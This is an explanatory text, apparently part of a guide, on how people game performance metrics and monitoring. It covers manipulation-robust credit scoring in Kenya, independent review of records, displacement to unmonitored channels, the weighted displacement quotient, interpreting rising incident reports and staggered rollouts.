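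### Scoring rules that expect manipulation

Some lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned what raises their limit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitated these lenders and used it to test a scoring rule that accounts for gaming. More than 1,500 people took part.

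In some weeks the app only recorded phone use, which the researchers compared with traits such as income. In other weeks it paid people to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example about 12 US cents for every call they received. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Finally, the app offered people up to about $10 if it classified them as, say, high earners based on their phone use. The researchers chose at random whether the app used an ordinary scoring rule or an adjusted one, and whether people saw the rule.

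The adjusted rule uses the same relation as Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which people change a behaviour by its weight in the score divided by a factor for how hard it is to change. The estimated factor for sending texts was only 0.035. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, which should make people send about 11 fewer texts a week. The adjusted rule deducted 0.107 cents, which should reduce texts by about three a week, and moved some of the weight to evening texts, which were slightly harder to manipulate. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, whose factor was 0.48. Either rule should lead people to make only about one extra call.

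The lender could allow for gaming if everyone sent 11 fewer texts, but people differ in how well they game a score. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. An unadjusted score therefore partly measures skill at gaming.

The table shows the typical difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given each person's actual traits. The figures combine income with several other traits.

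| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed adjusted one increased error by only 9%. The adjusted rule was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one when nobody had a reason to game it. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance.

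Neither rule was accurate even before anyone gamed it, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the adjustment than about the value of such scores. The costs of gaming can also change, for instance if texts become cheaper. Few employers could pay staff to distort their work for several weeks to estimate those costs. As an alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess them. The guesses were only loosely related to the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30), but in simulations, using them improved the rule for one of two traits and made little difference for the other.

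Disclosure also requires a rule that people can understand. In focus groups, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) found that participants had trouble with decimals, so the app described payments "per 10 texts" and let people try different amounts on a slider. The rules used at most three behaviours. If a lender's score combines a thousand behaviours, applicants may not understand it even if the lender publishes every weight.

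### Lowering the stakes

The adjusted rule mostly gave less weight to what people could easily change. Frankel and Kartik make a general case for this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). A decision-maker who gives manipulable data less weight than it seems to deserve wastes some information, but people manipulate the data less, and decisions become more accurate overall. This policy is hard to keep to because once fairly honest data has arrived, the decision-maker is tempted to rely on it more heavily, and people who expect that will manipulate it after all. Publishing the weights in advance makes it harder to go back on them.

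Reducing the gain from breaking a rule can replace extra checks. In the example with a fine of 3, the factory broke the rule despite random visits because it gained 1 a day by doing so, while the average fine was 0.5 a day. If cleaner equipment became cheaper and the gain fell to 0.4, the same visits would be enough to make the factory obey every day. With the gain still at 1, the inspector would have to visit on more than two days in six to get the same result.

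The Chilean trial offers some support for this approach. It also tested a campaign to inform consumers, which could make illegal fish less profitable wherever the inspectors were. The campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective monitoring scheme, according to Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019). It was almost as cost-effective and easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

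Stakes include reprimands as well as money. The Washington police, for example, could keep publishing daily crime counts without the chief berating commanders whose numbers rise. But lower stakes also weaken the incentive for real improvement, which matters more for a hospital waiting list than for a token leaderboard.

Another option is to reward people for reaching an adequate level but not for exceeding it. Manheim thinks this can stop salespeople who have reached their target from pestering customers. But it also concentrates the pressure around the threshold, where English emergency departments recorded so many patient departures. A limit can even become a goal, and Manheim cites the limits on airline crews' working hours, which gave airlines a figure to schedule up to.

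### Who reviews the records

Reviewers should not report to anyone responsible for the metric. Washington's police lost that protection when they disbanded their review unit. Reviewers should also not depend on the people they review for pay or future work, as the auditors in Gujarat and the monitoring firms in China did. Independent reviewers will know less about the work and will sometimes mistake a joke for an insult, so a manager should be able to explain a record to them but not decide how they count it.

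Reviewers checking whether a written account was put in the right category should choose a category themselves before they see the original one. Otherwise they may accept any label that looks reasonable. They should also record the direction of each disagreement. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the category of 12 out of 100 police reports. If the officers chose the lesser offence in six of the 12, carelessness is a likely explanation. If they chose it in 11, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because errors that were equally likely to go either way would be that lopsided only about 0.3% of the time. An officer can defeat this check by leaving details such as a broken lock out of the narrative, so reviewers also need to phone some of the victims.

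A log of changes should show the old entry, the new one, who made the change, when and why. The log is useful only if someone outside the unit reads it. Nobody can read every entry, so the reader could start with changes that improved the metric shortly before a deadline. The organisation could also require a second person to approve any change that improves the metric. This would delay or prevent some honest corrections, so the metric would look slightly worse than it should.

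Staff and victims need a way to report problems without going through the manager whose figures would look worse as a result. Victims could also help check the records if they knew what they contained. For example, a householder who receives a letter describing a burglary as "unlawful entry" can object, and the letter costs very little to send. Reports of problems should not count against the unit in the same metric, or its manager will have a new reason to discourage them.

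Finally, someone should regularly look for the nearest unmonitored substitute. In the first round, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming", designers imagine how people could exploit a metric before it is introduced. The people being measured may have better ideas than the designers. The researchers in Kenya held focus groups to find the easiest ways of changing each behaviour, which *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, compares to hiring friendly hackers. An organisation could repeat the exercise each year by asking staff what they would do if a number had to improve by Friday. It could then track one or two of the most likely substitutes without tying rewards to them, so that nobody has a reason to game those too.

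### Privacy and the risk of driving people away

Monitoring each new substitute intrudes further into people's lives, and the intrusion may itself push more behaviour out of view. Suppose the firm's staff commit 200 abusive acts in a month, of which 100 are on scanned channels, 60 on a phone app and 40 in person. The firm now insists on scanning the app as well, which should raise coverage from 50% to 80%. If staff respond by moving half of the abuse on the scanned channels and the app to a service the firm doesn't know about, coverage falls to 40%. Many harmless conversations will probably move too, so the firm would lose records that might have settled a later dispute.

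Sampling reduces the intrusion. If reviewers read a random 2% of 40,000 messages, they see only 800. But if 160 of the 40,000 are abusive, the sample will contain only about three of those, enough to show that abuse occurs but not to find most of the victims. The firm must also store the other 39,200 messages, at least until it has drawn the sample, and staff may object to the storage as much as to the reading.

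The firm can also report results only for large groups. A figure for a department of 200 people is enough to judge whether a new policy has worked, and managers cannot use it to single out an employee. Small groups offer less protection, because if a team's count drops from five to zero in the month one person leaves, colleagues will link the earlier count to that person. Group figures cannot help a particular victim, so the firm would still need a complaints procedure for individual cases.

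Another safeguard is to collect less detail. The Kenyan app recorded when people called or texted but not what they said. Times and durations are enough to measure how quickly a helpline answers, but detecting insults requires a record of what was said.

An organisation can approve some private spaces. Bernstein's curtained factory lines are an encouraging example, partly because the factory still counted what they produced. The message-scanning firm could promise not to scan certain channels, such as those for union business or for trying out ideas, but let anyone who receives an abusive message there report it. Relying on reports can work for abuse because the victim sees the message, but it would not work for price-fixing, where everyone in the conversation wants to keep it secret.

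Banks have less freedom because they must keep business messages. But a bank could offer staff an archived version of WhatsApp for business messages without archiving their personal conversations. Staff who only wanted convenience would then have little reason to keep using unarchived channels for business.

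## Deciding whether conduct has changed

A bank that gives its staff an archived version of WhatsApp will probably see its archive grow. The growth shows that people use the new tool, but they may still discuss their most sensitive deals on private accounts. If the bank defines success only after seeing the results, anyone who wants the project to look good can probably find a number that improved.

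### Success criteria set in advance

Suppose the message-scanning firm has not yet switched on its scanner. Its managers could agree on a plan like this one and give a copy to someone they do not control, such as an external auditor:

- The aim is to reduce abusive acts among staff by at least a quarter within a year, on any channel or in person.
- An outside researcher will measure abuse with an anonymous survey, and the firm will not judge managers on its results.
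- The survey will ask separately about the likeliest substitutes, which are private phone apps, phone calls and leaving people out of meetings.
- The first survey will take place before the firm announces the scanner or the monthly count.
- After 12 months, the managers will compare the results with the aim and decide whether to keep, change or drop the scanner.

Under this plan, the scanner has failed if the monthly count halves but the survey finds as much abuse as before.

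The first survey has to come before the metric is announced because people may change their behaviour as soon as they hear about it. If staff moved their insults to private phones in the week of the announcement, a first survey a month later would find heavy phone use but miss the move. The firm can ask early without deceiving anyone by adding the questions to its regular staff survey. If the law and its own privacy promises allow, it could also run the scanner on a sample of old messages to learn what the count would have been before the announcement.

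The survey must be large enough to detect the change the firm hopes for. If the share of staff who suffer abuse in a given month fell from 10% to 7.5%, a firm with 1,000 replies to each survey would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. It would need about 2,000 replies to each survey for an 80% chance. A smaller firm would have to ask about a longer period, which people remember less well, or accept that it can detect only larger changes.

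The COPS Office, the part of the US Department of Justice that supports local policing, gives similar advice in a guide to crime displacement. Before police act on a problem, it tells them to work out where the problem might move and to take a baseline there too. They should ask, for example, how much offenders depend on the behaviour, whether they know other places to do it and whether they have the skills to do something else. The guide also recommends allowing enough time to detect displacement, which may emerge gradually.

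According to the same guide, police need not look for displacement if the problem has not shrunk in the area they targeted. That is reasonable if they measure the problem the same way throughout, but it would be risky for a firm that knows only its own count, because stricter reviewers could raise r enough to hide a fall in s.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a simple way to compare what a programme gained in one place with what happened next door. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed the weighted displacement quotient:

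WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Here A is the number of incidents in the targeted area, B the number in a neighbouring area they might move to, and C the number in a similar area that the programme should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after.

Suppose incidents in the monitored area fall from 100 to 60, those in the neighbouring area rise from 50 to 65, and the comparison area stays at 200. The numerator is 65/200 − 50/200 = 0.075, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2. The quotient is −0.375, so over a third of the reduction (15 of 40 incidents) was displaced.

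Cahill (2011) explains how to interpret other values of the quotient in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*. A value between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved to the neighbouring area, but the programme still reduced crime overall. Below −1, the increase in the neighbouring area outweighed the targeted area's gain. A positive value means that the neighbouring area improved as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. These readings hold only if the targeted area improved relative to the comparison area, because the quotient is also positive when the targeted and neighbouring areas both get worse.

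The comparison area can change the verdict. If its incidents had fallen from 200 to 160, the same programme would have a quotient of −1.25. We would then expect incidents to fall by a fifth everywhere without the programme, to 80 in the monitored area and 40 in the neighbouring one. The programme would have prevented only 20 incidents in the monitored area, while the neighbouring area had 25 more than expected.

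The quotient does not show how much of the change could be chance. In the first example, the rise from 50 to 65 is only slightly larger than the ordinary variation in counts of that size. The data would fit anything from no displacement to displacement of nearly the whole gain. According to Cahill, Bowers and Johnson intended the quotient to detect possible displacement, not to measure its absolute size.

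Results can also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Cahill studied crime around rebuilt public housing in two American cities, using one ring up to 1,000 feet from each site and another from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The quotients for different rings and periods consistently indicated that benefits had spread in Washington, D.C., but they were mixed in Milwaukee, where some indicated displacement. An analyst who chose the ring and period after seeing the results could have reported either outcome for Milwaukee, so the plan should specify which ring and period to use.

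The neighbouring area should not be too large either. Fifteen extra incidents are hard to detect in a district that normally has 2,000, because the count typically varies by about 45.

For the firm, A could be abuse on scanned channels, B abuse on private apps, and C abuse in a subsidiary without a scanner. All three numbers should come from the survey. If A came from the scanner's log and reviewers had become more lenient, the quotient would count the missing records as a fall in abuse. When there are several possible substitutes, the firm can add up the changes. In an example from the COPS Office, crime falls by 100 in the targeted area, rises by 50 in one neighbouring area and falls by 25 in another, for a net fall of 75.

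Counts give every incident the same weight, however harmful it is. If burglars turn to petty theft, the public may be better off even if the number of crimes stays the same, but not if they turn to armed robbery. The firm should decide beforehand whether an insult on a private phone is less harmful than the same insult in front of the whole team.

### Displacement is not inevitable

Clamping down on conduct in one place does not always move it elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder or less rewarding in particular situations. Across the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations, researchers observed displacement in 26% and a diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the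 targeted area.

One reason people don't switch to a substitute is that it often isn't worth the trouble. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. The benefits of a measure can also spread beyond where it applies, because offenders don't know exactly where that is and hold back more widely than they need to. Staff who are unsure which channels the firm scans may do the same.

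These percentages are a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and that most could not compare the displacement with the gain. The review could also have missed displacement to places or crimes for which the researchers had no data.

The findings are good evidence that some improvements are real, but 26% is probably a poor estimate of the risk at a bank or in the message-scanning firm. According to the COPS Office, displacement is more likely when people are strongly motivated, know the alternative well and have it close by. A burglar who moves to another town has to learn the streets, whereas an employee who moves to a private app already has it installed and has colleagues who use it.

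### When a rising count is good news

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found more drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, though Edmondson had expected fewer. Medical investigators looked for errors in eight units over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. The rate of actual and potential harm from errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. It was higher in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74.

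Edmondson's explanation is that people in well-led units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one clear exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

The best evidence comes from comparing errors by how investigators found them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports. Its correlation with errors that also showed up in the charts was 0.31 and not statistically significant. We would expect this if good managers mainly affected reporting, because staff cannot as easily keep an error out of a chart review. But with only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson acknowledges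 that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected, so it does not show that the well-led units were safer.

Reports also appear to be a poor measure of safety in larger datasets. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found no relationship between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were (a correlation of −0.01), though death rates are a crude measure of safety. Hospitals reported more incidents where staff said that management encouraged reporting (0.26) and fewer where staff said that management punished those involved (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so most of the variation in reporting has other causes.

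According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), a low recording rate may indicate under-recording, and a high one may reflect a more open culture. Between January and March 2026, general hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 patient days. Differences in safety probably do not explain all of this nearly 14-fold gap.

### Separating more reports from more harm

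An organisation whose incident count has risen can begin by splitting the count by severity. Serious incidents are harder to hide, so a broken leg is more likely than a sprain to reach an injury log. Suppose a hospital's reports of minor incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,800 in a year, while its reports of serious ones rise from 50 to 52. If incidents of every severity had become 80% more common, there should have been about 90 serious ones. Better reporting is therefore the more likely explanation, provided that staff did not start grading serious incidents as minor. In NHS England's figures, 94% of incidents with a recorded degree of harm involved low or no physical harm, so a hospital's total is a poor measure of serious harm.

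The hospital can also search for errors in the same way each year and check how many of them staff had reported. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen charts and find 200 errors, 40 of which staff had reported. A year later they read another 2,000 and find 160 errors, 80 of which staff had reported. Errors have fallen by a fifth, but reports have doubled because staff now report half of the errors instead of a fifth. This method misses errors that leave no trace in a chart. Combining the chart reviews and staff reports by capture–recapture would estimate those too.

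The firm can do something similar by asking people in its survey whether they suffered abuse and, if so, whether they reported it. If fewer people suffer abuse but a larger share of them report it, a rise in the number of reports is good news.

Managers may accept a falling count of reports as proof of better conduct and explain away a rising one as better reporting, so they never have to admit failure. The plan should therefore state what would count as evidence that conduct has worsened, such as a rise in serious cases or in the survey's estimate of abuse, whatever happens to the number of reports.

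### Staggered introduction

Even if the survey shows less abuse after a year, the scanner may not be the cause. A notorious manager may have left, or the firm may have hired fewer people. To find out, the firm can introduce the scanner in some departments before others and survey all of them throughout.

Suppose it has 12 departments and randomly picks four to start in January, four in May and four in September. The table shows invented survey results, in abusive acts per 100 staff.

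| Departments | Before | January–April | May–August | September–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in January | 20 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Start in May | 20 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Start in September | 20 | 19 | 18 | 12 |

Between January and April, abuse falls by 6 in the first group and by 1 in the others. Abuse in the first group would have fallen by 1 anyway, so the scanner's effect is about 5. The same calculation for the second group in May, using the third group for comparison, also gives 5. A coincidence such as a manager's departure might explain one of these drops but is unlikely to explain both. By September every department has a scanner, so the last drop is weaker evidence because there is no group left to compare it with.

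Without drawing lots, managers would tend to start with the departments that had just had their worst months. Those departments would probably improve anyway through regression to the mean. Random selection also makes it easier to calculate how likely a result is to arise by chance. There are 495 ways to choose four departments out of 12, so if the scanner had no effect, the four that started first would have a 1 in 495 chance of being the four with the largest falls.

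The firm should compare each new group with departments that have not started yet, rather than with earlier starters. Staff in the first group may learn to evade the scanner during the spring, and abuse there may rise again from 14 to 17. If abuse in the second group then falls by 6 in May, comparing it with the first group would suggest an effect of 9, but 3 of that would come from the first group's relapse.

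People in departments still waiting for the scanner may also hear about it and become more careful, in which case the comparison will understate its effect. The comparison will overstate the effect if a manager in a scanned department starts picking on people in an unscanned one. Departments in separate buildings or cities are less likely to affect each other.

The firm could also stagger the consequences by giving every department a scanner but at first holding only some managers accountable for the count. Any difference between the departments would then come from turning the count into a target. The survey would also measure the real goal, which Courty and Marschke's test requires.

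### Reading the results together

In the table below, the metric is a count of recorded problems. The independent measure covers problems on every channel, and the substitute channels are those the organisation named in its plan. "Down" and "up" mean changes too large to be chance, measured relative to the comparison group if there is one.

| Metric | Independent measure | Substitute channels | Likely reading | Next check |
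|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Flat or down | Conduct has improved | See whether the gain lasts, and whether it recurs in groups that start later |
| Down | Down | Up | Conduct has improved, but some of it has moved | Calculate the displacement quotient and compare severity |
| Down | Flat | Up | Conduct has moved | Find out why people switched and whether the new conduct is more harmful |
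| Down | Flat | Flat | People record fewer problems, or conduct has moved to a channel missing from the plan | Audit dismissed and altered records, and ask staff what else people use |
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | People report or detect more | Check serious cases and the share of victims who report |
| Up | Up | Flat or up | Conduct has become worse | Look for the cause, including resentment of the monitoring |
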